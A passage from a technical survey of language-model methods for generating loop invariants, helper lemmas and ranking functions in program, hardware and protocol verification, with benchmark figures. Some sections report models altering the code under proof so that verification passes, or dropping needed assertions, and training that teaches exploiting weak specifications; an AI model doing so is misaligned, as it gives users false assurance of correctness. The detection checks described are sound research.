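| GPT-4.1 | 55% | 93% | 445 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 45% | 91% | 439 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31% | 82% | 431 |
| o4-mini | 30% | 89% | 435 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47% | 90% | 443 |

With GPT-4.1 and the same limits on time and tokens, LaM4Inv solved 414 programs and Clause2Inv solved 409. Clause2Inv took 12 seconds per success, compared with 56 for LORIS. On 50 further programs with nonlinear properties, LORIS solved 45 with GPT-4.1 and 47 with either o4-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Clause2Inv solved between 42 and 46 of them, depending on the model, and LaM4Inv solved at most 30.

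The experiments don't show how much of the improvement comes from the diagnosis and how much from trying again, because they include no version of LORIS that spends the same budget on fresh attempts. Fresh attempts help a lot. The model o4-mini succeeded on its first attempt in only 30% of runs, but it solved 324 of the 460 programs (70%) on the first attempt of at least one of the five runs. Feedback raised the number solved to 435, and the programs that o4-mini solved through feedback took only 1.19 rounds on average, so the diagnosis probably contributes too.

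LORIS fails when the model gets the program's overall behavior wrong. In one program, a branch that negates y can never run, but GPT-4.1 treated it as reachable, and the feedback led it to refine its description of negative values instead of ruling them out. LORIS also failed on a loop like the one in j, k and t from the section on counterexamples, where the invariant must treat the two values of a flag separately. The model proposed the right two cases but didn't mention the flag. When preservation failed, it weakened the guess to a statement about divisibility by 4, which was inductive but too weak.

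In the most recent work, *Compositional Loop Invariant Inference for Multiphase Programs via Structured Neurosymbolic Reasoning* (2026), a system called CLOVER has the model treat one sequence of branches at a time. If the combined invariant fails, CLOVER traces the counterexample to the responsible sequence and repairs only that part.

### Programs that change memory

These results all concern programs that calculate with numbers. Much real code works with linked lists, trees and other structures in memory, where two pointers may lead to the same cell, so a change made through one also affects the other. An invariant for such code has to rule out unwanted sharing.

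Separation logic does this with a special form of "and". The formula P * Q means that memory splits into two parts with no cell in common, one satisfying P and the other Q. Let list(v) mean that v points to a linked list that ends properly. Consider a loop that reverses a list by repeatedly taking the first cell from the list at v and putting it at the front of the list at w. A suitable invariant is

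list(w) * list(v).

At the start, w is empty and v is the whole list. Each pass redirects one cell of v's list to point at w. Since the two lists share no cells, this extends the list at w and leaves the rest of v's list intact. When v is empty, list(w) remains. The invariant proves that the program never damages the list structure, but proving that the order is reversed would require a statement about the list's contents.

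*Towards General Loop Invariant Generation* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced LIG-MM, a benchmark of 312 such programs. Of these, 187 come from university homework and 83 from the Linux kernel, the GNU C library and two small operating systems. GPT-4 found a valid invariant for 12.5% of the programs in one attempt and for 17.7% in eight. SLING, an older tool that infers invariants from observed executions, succeeded on 12.8% and 21.8%. AutoSpec, a language-model system designed for numerical programs, solved none.

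Their own system, LLM-SE, solved 38.8% in one attempt and 43.0% in eight, with a model of only 350 million parameters. It executes the loop body symbolically several times to get an exact description of memory after each pass. For the reversal loop, these descriptions contain a chain of individual cells that grows with each pass. The model has to recognise the chain as an instance of "list segment" and replace it, and a solver checks the replacement. Liu and colleagues had no labelled invariants, so they generated 200,000 training examples by automatically expanding such definitions and trained the model to reverse the expansion. Without this training and the data augmentation, the one-attempt rate fell to 8.3%.

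GPT-4's figures are now out of date, but later work still deals mostly with numerical programs. LORIS and LimICE were both evaluated on numerical benchmarks. Li, Yan and colleagues outline an extension of LORIS to separation logic but have not tested it. The extension would need a different solver and a translator that can handle statements about memory. VerIbmc is a partial exception, since one of its five test collections includes pointers and arrays.

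### Do stronger models make repair algorithms unnecessary?

Bharti and colleagues attribute their results mainly to the choice of reasoning models, not to the verifier, and o1 needed no repair. VerIbmc offers similar evidence, since its symbolic additions helped a weak model considerably but a strong one hardly at all. On this view, the elaborate algorithms compensated for the weaknesses of earlier models, and a good model with a simple retry loop will replace them.

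LORIS provides the best evidence against this, because it did better relative to Clause2Inv with a stronger model, at least within one family. With GPT-4o-mini, LORIS succeeded in slightly fewer runs than Clause2Inv (81.9% against 82.6%), but with GPT-4.1 it succeeded in more (93.1% against 84.9%). Li, Yan and colleagues conclude that better models make better use of a precise diagnosis. How an algorithm's advantage changes with model strength may depend on the kind of algorithm, since a strong model can recombine clauses unaided, whereas a diagnosis gives it information that it did not have.

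The choice of model still makes a large difference. *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026) tested models on filling in missing parts of proofs about Rust programs. For loop invariants, scores ranged from 10% for Qwen 3 in "thinking" mode to 69% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a wider spread than for any other part of the proofs. Qwen 3 scored 27% with thinking switched off, so longer reasoning does not always help. A good algorithm can make up for some of the difference between models on easy problems. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the number of problems LimICE solved fell from 349 to 326 of the 367 linear ones, but from 47 to 32 of the 50 nonlinear ones.

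Much of the disagreement comes from the benchmarks. The 133 Code2Inv programs are small and have been public for years, and both LaM4Inv and Clause2Inv had already solved nearly all of the 316 programs in their own evaluations. When almost every method succeeds, repair has little room to improve the results. Some of the programs may also have been in the models' training data. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Loop Invariant Generation via Weakest Precondition Reasoning* (2025) tries to limit this problem by taking many programs from works published after the model's training cutoff and translating older ones from C to Java. However, a model that remembers a program's invariant can still reuse it after the syntax changes.

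For short numerical loops, the choice between a stronger model and a cleverer algorithm is mostly a matter of cost. Loops with several phases and programs that change memory are harder, and there is still room for improvement on them. But LORIS's most capable models date from 2025, so its results don't show how much repair today's strongest models need on such programs.

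## Invariants for annotated programs, hardware and protocols

In benchmarks of short numerical loops, one invariant is usually enough to complete the proof. Larger verification projects need many annotations at once, including invariants for several loops, intermediate facts, and auxiliary theorems. The proposer has to find them all, and the solver can still fail to finish checking them even when every statement is true.

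### One annotated method

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a similar tool for Rust. The user supplies the specification, and the proposer adds annotations that connect it to the code. The following method, adapted from one in Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, looks for a value in an array:

```
method IndexOf(key: int, a: array<int>) returns (pos: int)
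  ensures 0 <= pos <= a.Length
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < pos ==> a[j] != key
  ensures pos < a.Length ==> a[pos] == key
{
  pos := 0;
  while pos < a.Length && a[pos] != key
    invariant 0 <= pos <= a.Length
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < pos ==> a[j] != key
  {
    pos := pos + 1;
  }
}
```

The "ensures" lines are the specification. They require pos to be the first position of key, or the array's length if key does not occur. Dafny derives the proof obligations and sends them to Z3 as SMT queries:

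- Entry: pos is 0, so the range invariant holds, and the "forall" invariant holds because no j satisfies 0 ≤ j < 0.
- Array access: the loop condition reads a[pos] only if pos < a.Length, and the range invariant gives 0 ≤ pos, so the access is safe.
- Preservation: the loop body runs only if pos < a.Length and a[pos] differs from key, so both invariants still hold after pos grows by 1.
- Exit: the loop stops either because a[pos] equals key or because pos is at least a.Length, in which case the range invariant forces pos = a.Length. Either way, the "forall" invariant says that key does not occur earlier.
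- Termination: a.Length − pos decreases at each pass and never falls below zero. Dafny guesses this simple ranking function by itself.

Without the range invariant, Dafny could not rule out that pos is a.Length + 1 after the loop, and the proof would fail.

Even correct invariants may not be enough to complete a proof. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) gives an example in which a loop counts how often a key occurs among the first i elements of an array. On exit, the invariant describes `a[..a.Length]`, whereas the specification mentions `a[..]`. Both expressions mean the whole array, but the proof fails until somebody adds the line `assert a[..] == a[..a.Length];`. An assertion is a fact that Dafny must prove at that point and can use afterwards. Longer arguments can go in lemmas, which are separately proved theorems that the code can call.

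### DafnyPro and its successors

DafnyPro gives a language model up to ten attempts to annotate a program and adds three mechanisms:

- Rejecting edits: models return the whole program and sometimes change the code to make the proof pass. One model replaced `b := a + 1` with `b := a`. DafnyPro parses the answer, removes the annotations and rejects the attempt unless the remaining code matches the original.
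- Pruning: if some invariants are not inductive, DafnyPro deletes them and tries to complete the proof without them, much as Houdini does. If this fails, it restores them, since a later attempt may repair one that the proof needs.
- Proof strategies: an expert wrote eight general hints, such as the assertion about array slices. The model receives them along with its failed attempts and picks the relevant ones.

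The main test was DafnyBench, 782 programs with their annotations removed. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DafnyPro verified 86% of them, 16 percentage points more than the same model did with only Dafny's error messages. The hints contributed about 10 points and pruning about 3. Most of the rest came from repairing the benchmark, because 70 of the programs did not compile. None of the eight hints is specific to one program, so much of the knowledge the model lacked was about how to write proofs that Dafny accepts.

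Newer models can do without the hints. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro up to 20 attempts, with Dafny's error messages and a running summary of lessons from earlier attempts. The system verified 725 of the 782 programs (92.7%), compared with 68.5% in a single attempt. It did less well when it also had to write the code, verifying 56% of 250 competition problems with formal specifications and only 28% of the hardest 50.

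Ma and colleagues trained models against the verifier. As in Code2Inv, the reward gives partial credit. It is based on the weighted share of proof obligations that an attempt discharges, with totals fixed in advance so that adding trivial invariants doesn't raise the reward. On held-out DafnyBench programs, where the model had to write both code and proof, the success rate rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. With an all-or-nothing reward, it reached 71.0%. These percentages all match fractions of 62, so the test set is probably small. Tan (2026) observed in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that this kind of training can also teach a model to exploit weak specifications.

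### Larger programs

System software needs few loop invariants. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) collects 849 proof tasks from eight verified Rust projects, including operating systems and a memory allocator. Loop invariants make up less than 2% of the human-written proof lines, compared with 64% in an older benchmark of small programs. The proofs rely more on lemmas, with an average of 2.6 per task.

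Claude Opus 4.5 proved 94% of the tasks with a generic coding agent. It was given the statements of the human experts' lemmas, but not their proofs. On the 460 tasks where the experts had used lemmas, removing these statements reduced its success rate from 92% to 87%. On the hardest project, a controller for the cluster-management system Kubernetes, it proved only 41% without the lemma statements, at an average cost of $96 per task. Memorisation probably does not explain the high scores, since Opus 4.5 proved 93% of the tasks from one of the operating systems, which was not public when the models were trained.

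Each task came as a single file with every definition the proof needs. In a real repository, the proposer must also find these definitions. *KVerus* (2026), a system built for that setting, succeeded on 51% of repository-level tasks, although this figure is not directly comparable with the single-file results.

In very large proofs, the solver becomes an obstacle. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) used Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 to verify 37 published algorithms, with over 74,000 lines of Dafny and more than 2,300 lemmas. They found that the main difficulty was often proof engineering rather than the mathematics. In the Lengauer–Tarjan graph algorithm, the main method still had 36 timeouts because Z3 received too many invariants and definitions at once. Claude hid the definitions and had each lemma reveal only those it needed. This removed all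 the timeouts and cut the solver's work from 2.1 billion resource units to 144 million, without changing the specification.

A solver can also time out on a statement that is false. Wesselink and colleagues tested seven statements that still failed to verify after every such technique, and all seven were false. For the largest algorithm, which tests whether a graph stays connected after the removal of any two vertices, one invariant needed many revisions before it was both true and inductive. Finding invariants therefore remains a problem even with better handling of the solver.

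### Hardware: k-induction and helper lemmas

A digital circuit can be seen as one endless loop that updates all its registers on every clock tick. An invariant therefore has to describe the whole design.

*Large Lemma Miners* (Peled, Kroening and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an arbiter, a circuit that shares a resource between two clients. Registers req0 and req1 record the clients' requests, and ack0 and ack1 record which client has access. If both clients keep requesting and one has access, each tick flips both ack registers, so the clients take turns. The property to prove is that if client 1 is requesting while client 0 has access, client 1 has access after the next tick.

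This property is true but not inductive. If all four registers are 1, the next tick sets both ack registers to 0, which violates the property. The arbiter never reaches such a state, but the property does not exclude it. The lemma "ack0 and ack1 are never both 1" does. This lemma is inductive by itself, and together with the property it completes the proof.

k-induction can sometimes succeed without a lemma. It assumes the property in k successive states, not just one, and checks the next. The base case covers the first k states after reset. For the arbiter, k = 2 is enough. The state before the violation would have both ack registers at 1, and it would now need a predecessor, but no transition leads to such a state.

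This stops working if an enable signal freezes every register in the arbiter while it is off, and the property applies only to ticks when the signal is on. The circuit could then stay frozen with all four registers at 1 for any number of ticks and violate the property when the signal comes on, so no value of k rules this out. Ding, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *From Bounded to Unbounded RTL Proofs via Agentic Construction of Helper Assertions*, call this a spurious loop, a cycle of unreachable states with an exit to a violation. One can require the k states to be different, but the check needs more computation as k grows. The lemma excludes the loop for every k.

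### Language models as lemma miners

Peled and colleagues tested GPT-5 and five Claude models on 109 tasks, each a circuit with one property. The circuits include queues, buffers, arbiters and translations of small C loops. The verifier kept each proposed lemma that was inductive on its own or held for the first 30 cycles. It then added these lemmas to the property one at a time until the combination was inductive.

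Together, the configurations solved 98 tasks (90%). The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 94 across all its configurations. Excluding the tasks used as worked examples in the prompts, and variants of those tasks, the overall rate was 84%. Adding counterexamples to the feedback made the models perform worse, as it often did in VerIbmc.

For 31 of the tasks, at least one of three symbolic model checkers failed to find a proof within ten minutes. With a limit of one hour, the results on these were:

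| Method | Solved, of 31 |
|---|---|
| Best result from any language-model configuration | 27 |
| JasperGold | 25 |
| rIC3 | 13 |
| VC Formal | 13 |

This comparison favours the language models because it pools six models with several prompts each and uses only tasks on which a symbolic tool had struggled. The three symbolic tools together solved 30 of the 31 tasks. But they failed on different tasks, so lemmas from a language model could still help someone who has only one of them.

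Ding and colleagues give stronger evidence from industrial designs of up to 119,000 lines. Their system, AFRA, makes two main additions to a coding agent:

- Extra registers: the agent may add registers that record history, such as how many packets have entered the circuit. They play the same role as the counter k that somebody had to add to the running example for the template method. The added code cannot influence the circuit.
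- Spurious-loop search: the verifier looks for short spurious loops and shows them to the agent, which must find lemmas that exclude them. Once none remain, the agent can choose a larger k to deal with other counterexamples.

On 587 properties from 13 families of designs, AFRA with GPT-6.1-sol proved an average of 80.5% per family, compared with 36.4% for the same model in the ordinary Codex agent. The largest family has 288 properties, while some have three or four. AFRA proved about 64% of all the properties. On the five industrial families, a basic version proved 14%, the extra registers raised this to 37%, and the loop search raised it to 74%.

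Finding the lemmas was the main obstacle here. Jasper, a commercial verifier, ran alone for 12 hours and proved none of the ten industrial tasks that AFRA fully solved. With AFRA's lemmas, it proved each one in 1.6 to 21 minutes. The solver can still be too slow even with valid lemmas. For one large buffer in the tests of Peled and colleagues, the models found such lemmas, but the check exceeded its two-minute limit.

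All of these are safety properties. Proving that a circuit eventually responds requires ranking functions, which researchers have also trained neural networks to produce.

### Protocols and quantifiers

A distributed protocol coordinates machines that exchange messages, and it has to work for any number of them. Its invariants therefore need quantifiers instead of a list of individual machines, as in "for all servers s and t, if both are leaders in the same term, then s = t". Some invariants also need "there exists", for example to express that every quorum (a group of servers large enough to make a decision) contains a server with up-to-date information.

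Quantifiers can make the proof obligations undecidable. If the invariant uses only "for all" and the protocol's steps need no further objects, the solver can look for a step that breaks the invariant by naming the few machines involved and testing the invariant on those. But a clause of the form "for every m there is an n" introduces a new object n for each m. The clause then applies to n as well, which may require another object, and so on. The solver may continue forever without reaching a contradiction or a complete counterexample. No algorithm can avoid this in general, because satisfiability in first-order logic is undecidable.

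Some tools accept only protocols written in a decidable fragment of logic, such as EPR (effectively propositional logic), which restricts quantifiers and functions so that such chains must end. Cao, Wei and colleagues object in *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (2026) that this excludes common ways of modelling protocols. Their system, IC3Syn, searches for an invariant on a finite instance of the protocol and leaves the general proof for later.

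IC3Syn keeps the frames of IC3 but excludes bad states differently. When it finds a bad state with no predecessor in the previous frame, a language model proposes 10 to 15 quantified clauses that would exclude that state. One model checker discards the clauses that fail in a reachable state. Another accepts a clause only if it holds initially and the steps from the previous frame preserve it.

Two-phase commit, a protocol by which machines agree to commit or abort a transaction, shows why this helps. Cao and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.6 propose a complete invariant and gave it a counterexample after each failure. The model failed 44 times before the time limit. Many of the clauses it proposed were correct, but it often included the claim that an abort order implies that some machine did not vote yes. This is false, because a machine can vote yes and then crash. The counterexamples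 didn't show which clause was wrong. IC3Syn found an invariant in 171 seconds with two calls to the same model.

The full test had 29 protocols:

| Method | Protocols solved |
|---|---|
| IC3Syn with Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 |
| IC3Syn with Gemini 3 Flash | 27 |
| IC3PO, a symbolic tool | 26 |
| Endive, a symbolic tool that needs hand-written predicates | 24 of 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 23 |

On the easier protocols, the model alone was usually faster, often finishing in under 20 seconds while IC3Syn took up to several minutes. IC3Syn did better on the hard ones. Only IC3Syn solved a model of the MongoDB database's replication protocol, and the invariant it found includes clauses that mix "for all" with "there exists".

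An invariant that works on a finite instance may fail with more machines, so this result alone does not prove the protocol safe. Language-model agents therefore used TLAPS, a proof system for the modelling language TLA+, to write proofs that cover any number of machines, with little human help. TLAPS accepted the proofs for all 29 protocols.

The difficulty with two-phase commit was finding the invariant, but with the MongoDB protocol, checking was a serious obstacle too. The search took 75 minutes, much of it spent in the solver, where a single check could take more than 400 seconds. The general proof was over 3,000 lines long.

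## Ranking functions from neural networks and language models

Proving that a program finishes takes a ranking function, and even a very small loop can rule out the simplest kind. Here x and y are unbounded integers that may start at any value:

```
while (x > 0) {
    x = x - y;
    y = y + 1;
}
```

If y starts negative, x grows at first. From x = 5 and y = −2, x takes the values 5, 7, 8, 8, 7, 5, 2 and −2, and then the loop stops.

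As the first section mentioned, this loop has no linear ranking function. Li and colleagues prove this by supposing that f = ax + by + c is one. A single pass lowers f by

(ax + by + c) − (a(x − y) + b(y + 1) + c) = ay − b,

and this must be positive for every y, since y may start anywhere.

- If a is not zero, some y makes ay − b negative. A large negative y does so if a is positive, and a large positive y if a is negative.
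- If a is zero, b must be negative. Then f = by + c drops below zero once y is large enough, although x may still be positive and the loop still running.

The pair (−y, x) from the first section is a two-phase ranking function. At each pass, one component must be non-negative and decrease, and every component before it must be negative both before and after the pass. Here the non-negative, decreasing component is −y while y ≤ 0 and x once y is positive. Each phase can last only finitely many passes and never recurs after it ends.

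A single ranking function is enough if it may be nonlinear. *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs* (Medley and Manolios, 2026) gives one for the same loop with the sign of y reversed. For the version above, it becomes (y − 1)² + 2x, which is positive whenever x is positive and falls by exactly 1 on each pass.

### Ranking templates

The classical approach is the template method from the section on invariants, which fixes the shape of the function and solves for its coefficients. Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko published a complete method for linear ranking functions of linear loops in 2004. For the loop above, such a method can only show that no linear ranking function exists.

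Later templates combine several linear functions. One is the multiphase form, such as (−y, x). Another is the lexicographic form, which compares tuples the way a dictionary orders words. All components must be non-negative, and each step must lower some component without changing those before it, though later ones may rise. This form suits nested loops. For example, if an outer loop raises i up to k and an inner loop raises j from 0 to i, the tuple (k − i, i − j) works. Each inner pass lowers the second component and leaves the first unchanged, while each outer pass lowers the first and may raise the second.

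Jan Leike and Matthias Heizmann showed how to solve for the coefficients of all these forms with an SMT solver, even though the constraints are nonlinear. According to Li and colleagues, the remaining difficulty is choosing the template, which means deciding how many components to try and what each may look like. Trying many combinations takes a lot of computation.

Conditions joined by "or" are one source of trouble:

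```
while (x < y || x < z)
    x = x + 1;
```

No linear function works here. For example, y − x can be arbitrarily negative while x < z keeps the loop running. A two-phase template would succeed with (y − x − 1, z − x), but only if the tool tries two phases. The single function max(y − x, 0) + max(z − x, 0) also works, and it is a neural network with two neurons. Giacobbe, Kroening and Parsert (2022) use this example in *Neural Termination Analysis* to argue that small networks are a good general-purpose template.

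### Training a network on executions

Their tool, νTerm, analyses Java programs in three steps:

1. It runs the program on random inputs and records the variables each time execution reaches the head of the loop.
2. It trains a small network f to fall by at least some δ > 0 between consecutive records s and s′. The loss for each pair is max(f(s′) − f(s) + δ, 0), which is zero if f falls far enough and positive otherwise.
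3. An SMT solver searches all possible passes for one in which f falls by less than δ. If the answer is unsat, the loop terminates.

The function f is never negative, because each neuron outputs the maximum of zero and a linear expression, and the final layer adds these outputs with non-negative weights. The solver therefore doesn't have to check this property. With δ = 1, the network for the "or" loop gives the values 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 on a run that starts at x = 5, y = −3 and z = 10.

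Training uses only states that the program has reached, whereas the solver considers every state. An auxiliary invariant has to close this gap. Giacobbe and colleagues give this example:

```
j = i;
while (i < 100) {
    i = i + 1;
    j = i;
}
```

In every recorded state i equals j, so training may produce either 100 − i or 100 − j. The solver will refute 100 − j, because from i = 50 and j = 60, one pass sets j to 51 and the function rises from 40 to 49. The program never reaches that state, but the solver needs the invariant i = j to exclude it. νTerm looks for invariants by collecting conditions from the program's text and keeping those that the solver can prove. Stronger invariant generators, such as those in the earlier sections, could replace this heuristic.

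On 110 programs from two existing benchmarks, νTerm with seven neurons proved termination for 77% on average, fewer than the established tools AProVE (89%) and Ultimate (86%). On 14 further programs with "or" or nonlinear conditions, it proved 93%, while AProVE proved three programs and Ultimate one. Giacobbe and colleagues wrote those 14 programs to bring out differences between the tools, so the result doesn't show that such loops are common. One of the 14 programs repeats while 4a² ≤ n and adds 1 to a each time. The condition is nonlinear, but n − a + 1 is a valid ranking function, and a method that learns from executions can guess it without analysing the square.

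Some failures come from the data. The loop "while x > 0, set x to −2x + 10" makes more than one pass only if x starts at 1, 2, 3 or 4, so random inputs give the network almost nothing to learn from. Other failures come from the network, which cannot express whether a number is even. νTerm also makes only one attempt, so if the solver refutes the network, the answer is inconclusive.

### Circuits that must keep responding

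A circuit never terminates, but one often wants to prove that something good keeps happening, for instance that a device always becomes ready again. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to these liveness properties. Its example is a buffer that repeatedly fills up to seven packets and then empties completely. The property to prove is that the buffer is full infinitely often and empty infinitely often.

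The proof starts with the negated property, which a standard tool translates into a Büchi automaton, a small machine that reads the circuit's execution tick by tick. Some of its states are marked as "fair", and it can visit them infinitely often only on an execution that violates the property. In the example, the automaton waits in its first state and can move at any moment to one of two fair states. In one, it can continue only while the buffer is not full, so it can stay there forever only if the buffer is never full again. The other fair state does the same for "never empty again".

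A ranking function V takes the circuit's registers r and the automaton's state q. It must never rise, and it must fall at every step that leaves a fair state. No execution can then visit fair states infinitely often, so none violates the property. For the buffer, V in the "never full again" state can be one more than the number of ticks until the buffer is next full. V counts down from 14 to 1, where the automaton has no move, so V never has to jump back to 14. In the waiting state V is always 14, so the automaton's guess that the buffer will never be full again cannot raise it.

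Training resembles νTerm's. Each automaton state gets its own small network, with hidden layers of eight and five neurons. For a step from (r, q) to (r′, q′), the loss is

max(V(r′, q′) − V(r, q) + ε·F(q), 0),

where F(q) is 1 if q is fair and 0 otherwise, and ε is a small positive margin. The total loss has to reach exactly zero, since any remainder means that the training data already contain a counterexample.

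The trained network uses real numbers and the circuit uses bit-vectors, and solvers tend to be slow on queries that mix the two. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore multiply the weights by a power of two and round them to integers. The solver then checks, in a single bit-vector query, whether the integer network breaks the rule at any step of the circuit and automaton. Rounding can make a good network break the rule, but it cannot cause a false proof, because the solver checks the rounded version. Counterexamples go back into the training data, as in CEGIS, though only four tasks needed this.

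The test had 194 tasks with a limit of five hours each:

| Tool | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Neural model checking | 180 |
| Best commercial tool | 156 |
| nuXmv | 117 |
| ABC | 57 |

The tasks are different-sized versions of only ten designs, and the neural method's lead over the commercial tool comes from three of them (a delay timer, a Gray-code counter and a seven-segment display). The neural method completed all 95 tasks from these three designs, while the commercial tool completed 59. On the other seven designs, the commercial tool completed 97 tasks and the neural method completed 85. The neural method is also slow on easy problems. It usually needed minutes to verify a serial transmitter that the other tools in the table verified within seconds.

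Its worst result was on a VGA display controller, where it completed none of the ten tasks and the commercial tool completed all ten. Training settled in local minima, where no small change to the weights reduces the loss, so the loss stayed above zero and the solver had no candidate to check. Suitable networks did exist for at least nine of the tasks, because Giacobbe and colleagues solved that many in a separate experiment, using a single network that takes the automaton's state as an extra input. But this design solved only 39% of the whole set.

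### An invariant and a ranking function in one network

The 2024 conditions apply to every state of the circuit, including unreachable ones, so the method cannot prove a property that depends on excluding some of them. In 2025 the group removed this restriction. Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, in *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, add a threshold κ and treat the states with V ≤ κ as the invariant. There are two obligations:

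- V ≤ κ at every initial state.
- From any state with V ≤ κ, V does not rise, and it falls by at least 1 if the automaton's state is fair.

Preservation needs no separate check, since a system that starts at or below κ and never rises cannot leave the set.

They also replaced gradient descent with a mixed-integer solver, a program that optimises over integer unknowns under linear constraints. The solver looks for weights that satisfy every stored example exactly. If it fails, the network grows by one neuron and the solver tries again. The weights are already integers, so they need no rounding. The stored examples are all counterexamples from earlier guesses, and adding random executions brought no benefit.

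On 219 liveness tasks, the new method completed 192, nuXmv 180 and the 2024 method 172. The new method solved all ten VGA tasks but none of the 16 from a load-store unit, of which the 2024 method solved 15. On 206 pure safety tasks, nuXmv and ABC completed all of them, while the new method completed only 190. Its clearest advantage was on 209 properties that combine safety with liveness, where it completed 172 and nuXmv 154. Giacobbe and colleagues did not include a commercial tool this time. Almost half of all the tasks needed no hidden neurons, because a linear function for each automaton state was enough.

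### Language models as proposers

These networks are trained from scratch on each problem and do not use the program's text to guess a ranking function. A language model reads the code and can write a formula directly. *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification* (2024) also applies Loopy, the invariant pipeline described earlier, to termination. The model proposes ranking functions along with the invariants they need.

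PROTON 2.1 uses a much smaller model, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama fine-tuned to suggest ranking functions for programs that PROTON's symbolic part cannot settle. PROTON won the termination category of the 2026 software verification competition, but the language model probably contributed little to the win. When Li and colleagues ran the model without the rest of PROTON, it proved termination for 15 of 358 programs, and PROTON could prove all 15 without the model.

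Another option is to have the model guess an upper bound on the number of passes, as LIFT does in *LLM-Guided Loop Bound Generation for Program Termination Verification*. A bound is easier to get right because it can be far too high and still be correct. The first loop in this section takes seven passes from x = 5 and y = −2, so 19, the initial value of (y − 1)² + 2x, is a valid bound. Li and colleagues report that LIFT's developers chose bounds because a small error in a ranking function invalidates the whole proof.

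### RAINFALL: three ways to get it wrong

RAINFALL, which Li and colleagues presented in October 2026, has the model produce ranking functions anyway and relies on checks to catch the errors. It marks four slots in the program and the model fills them with code. For the first loop, a correct answer looks like this, with shortened variable names:

```
int old1, new1 = -y;                          // slot 1
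int old2, new2 = x;
while (x > 0) {
    old1 = new1; old2 = new2;                 // slot 2
    x = x - y;
    y = y + 1;
    new1 = -y; new2 = x;                      // slot 3
    assert (old1 >= 0 && old1 > new1)         // slot 4
        || (old1 < 0 && new1 < 0
            && old2 >= 0 && old2 > new2);
    assert new2 >= 0 || !(x > 0);
}
```

The extra variables store the ranking values before and after each pass. The first assertion is the two-phase condition, and the second requires the loop to have ended if x is negative. Proving termination now means proving these assertions, so an ordinary safety verifier, here UAutomizer, can do it and find any auxiliary invariants in the process.

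However, the model now writes the proof obligations as well as the certificate. The acceptance theorem assumed that trusted code generates the obligations, and RAINFALL has to restore that guarantee by inspecting what the model wrote. It makes three checks, and Li and colleagues show a failed candidate for each:

1. Is the program unchanged? One candidate used the single function x and replaced `x = x - y` with `x = x - 1`. Its assertions are true of the altered program and say nothing about the original. RAINFALL removes the inserted code and compares the syntax tree of what remains with the original. It also rejects inserted expressions that could change a program variable.
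2. Are the assertions complete? Another candidate had the right function, (−y, x), but left out `old2 > new2`. UAutomizer would have accepted it. The same assertions also hold for a loop that adds y to x whenever y is positive, and that loop can run forever.
3. Do the assertions hold? A third candidate used (−y, x − 2). UAutomizer found a counterexample that starts at x = 1 and y = 1. Both components are −1 there, so neither is non-negative although the loop is about to make another pass.

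After each failure, the model receives the faulty program and a specific explanation. In the third case, the model replaced x − 2 with x and the proof succeeded. Over the 170 programs of one benchmark, the first check caught 3 errors, the second 16 and the third 5. Without the first two checks, some of those errors could have led to false proofs.

There is a simpler design that avoids these two risks. The model supplies only the formulas and the type of ranking function, and trusted code writes the assertions. Li and colleagues tested this as a variant of RAINFALL, with the following results:

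| Tool | Programs proved, of 358 |
|---|---|
| RAINFALL | 333 |
| RAINFALL, formulas only | 326 |
| Loopy | 314 |
| PROTON 2.1 | 311 |
| UAutomizer | 283 |
| AProVE | 282 |

RAINFALL, its formulas-only variant and Loopy all used the same model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The variant was ahead on the first attempt, with 312 programs to RAINFALL's 302, and fell behind only after two rounds of repair. Letting the model write its own obligations brought a modest gain of seven programs.

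RAINFALL proved 22 more programs than PROTON 2.1, and together they proved 346. The two benchmarks overlap, so there are fewer than 358 distinct programs. On the 170-program benchmark, the model proved 145 on its first attempt. With up to five more attempts, it proved 155 when the feedback was only that the candidate had failed, and 161 with the full explanation. Most of the improvement came from the extra attempts. GPT-5.5 proved 163 of these programs, Claude Opus 4.7 proved 160, and Qwen-Plus 3.6 proved 138.

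Checking time also limited the results. Of the nine programs in this benchmark that RAINFALL failed to prove, five had candidates that UAutomizer could not settle within a minute. Three of those five passed with a ten-minute limit.

The programs behind these figures each have one loop, and Li and colleagues kept only those that terminate. The figures therefore don't show how much effort RAINFALL wastes on loops that run forever, for which it can only return "unknown". They also don't account for integer overflow.

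### Functions with several loops

Medley and Manolios tested language models on recursive functions that can contain several loops. Their verifier is the theorem prover ACL2s, which accepts a recursive function only with a proof that it terminates. The models can find ranking functions that no linear template would contain. For example, one recursive function triples a and doubles b as long as 0 < a < b. In two of twenty attempts, gpt-oss-120b proposed the ranking function 3b/a, rounded down. This works because each step reduces 3b/a to 2b/a, a drop of b/a, which is more than 1.

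To make memorised answers less useful, Medley and Manolios also generated new problems by joining two known functions, with a flag that determines which one runs. The sum of the two original ranking functions proves that the combination terminates. Yet gpt-oss-120b often failed on combinations of functions it could handle separately, even when the prompt explained how to combine the answers. Both models tested did best when they received only the error from their latest attempt, rather than a longer record of their mistakes.

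The termination analysis built into ACL2s is good at splitting a function into its separate loops but weak at finding unusual ranking functions. Medley and Manolios had it pass the loops it could not handle to the model one at a time, then assemble the full proof from the model's answers. The combination solved 39% more problems than the model alone and more than three times as many as the built-in analysis. The benchmark favours this method because splitting a joined function recovers exactly the two functions it came from. Loops in ordinary programs share variables and may be harder to separate.

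## Producing Lyapunov and barrier candidates

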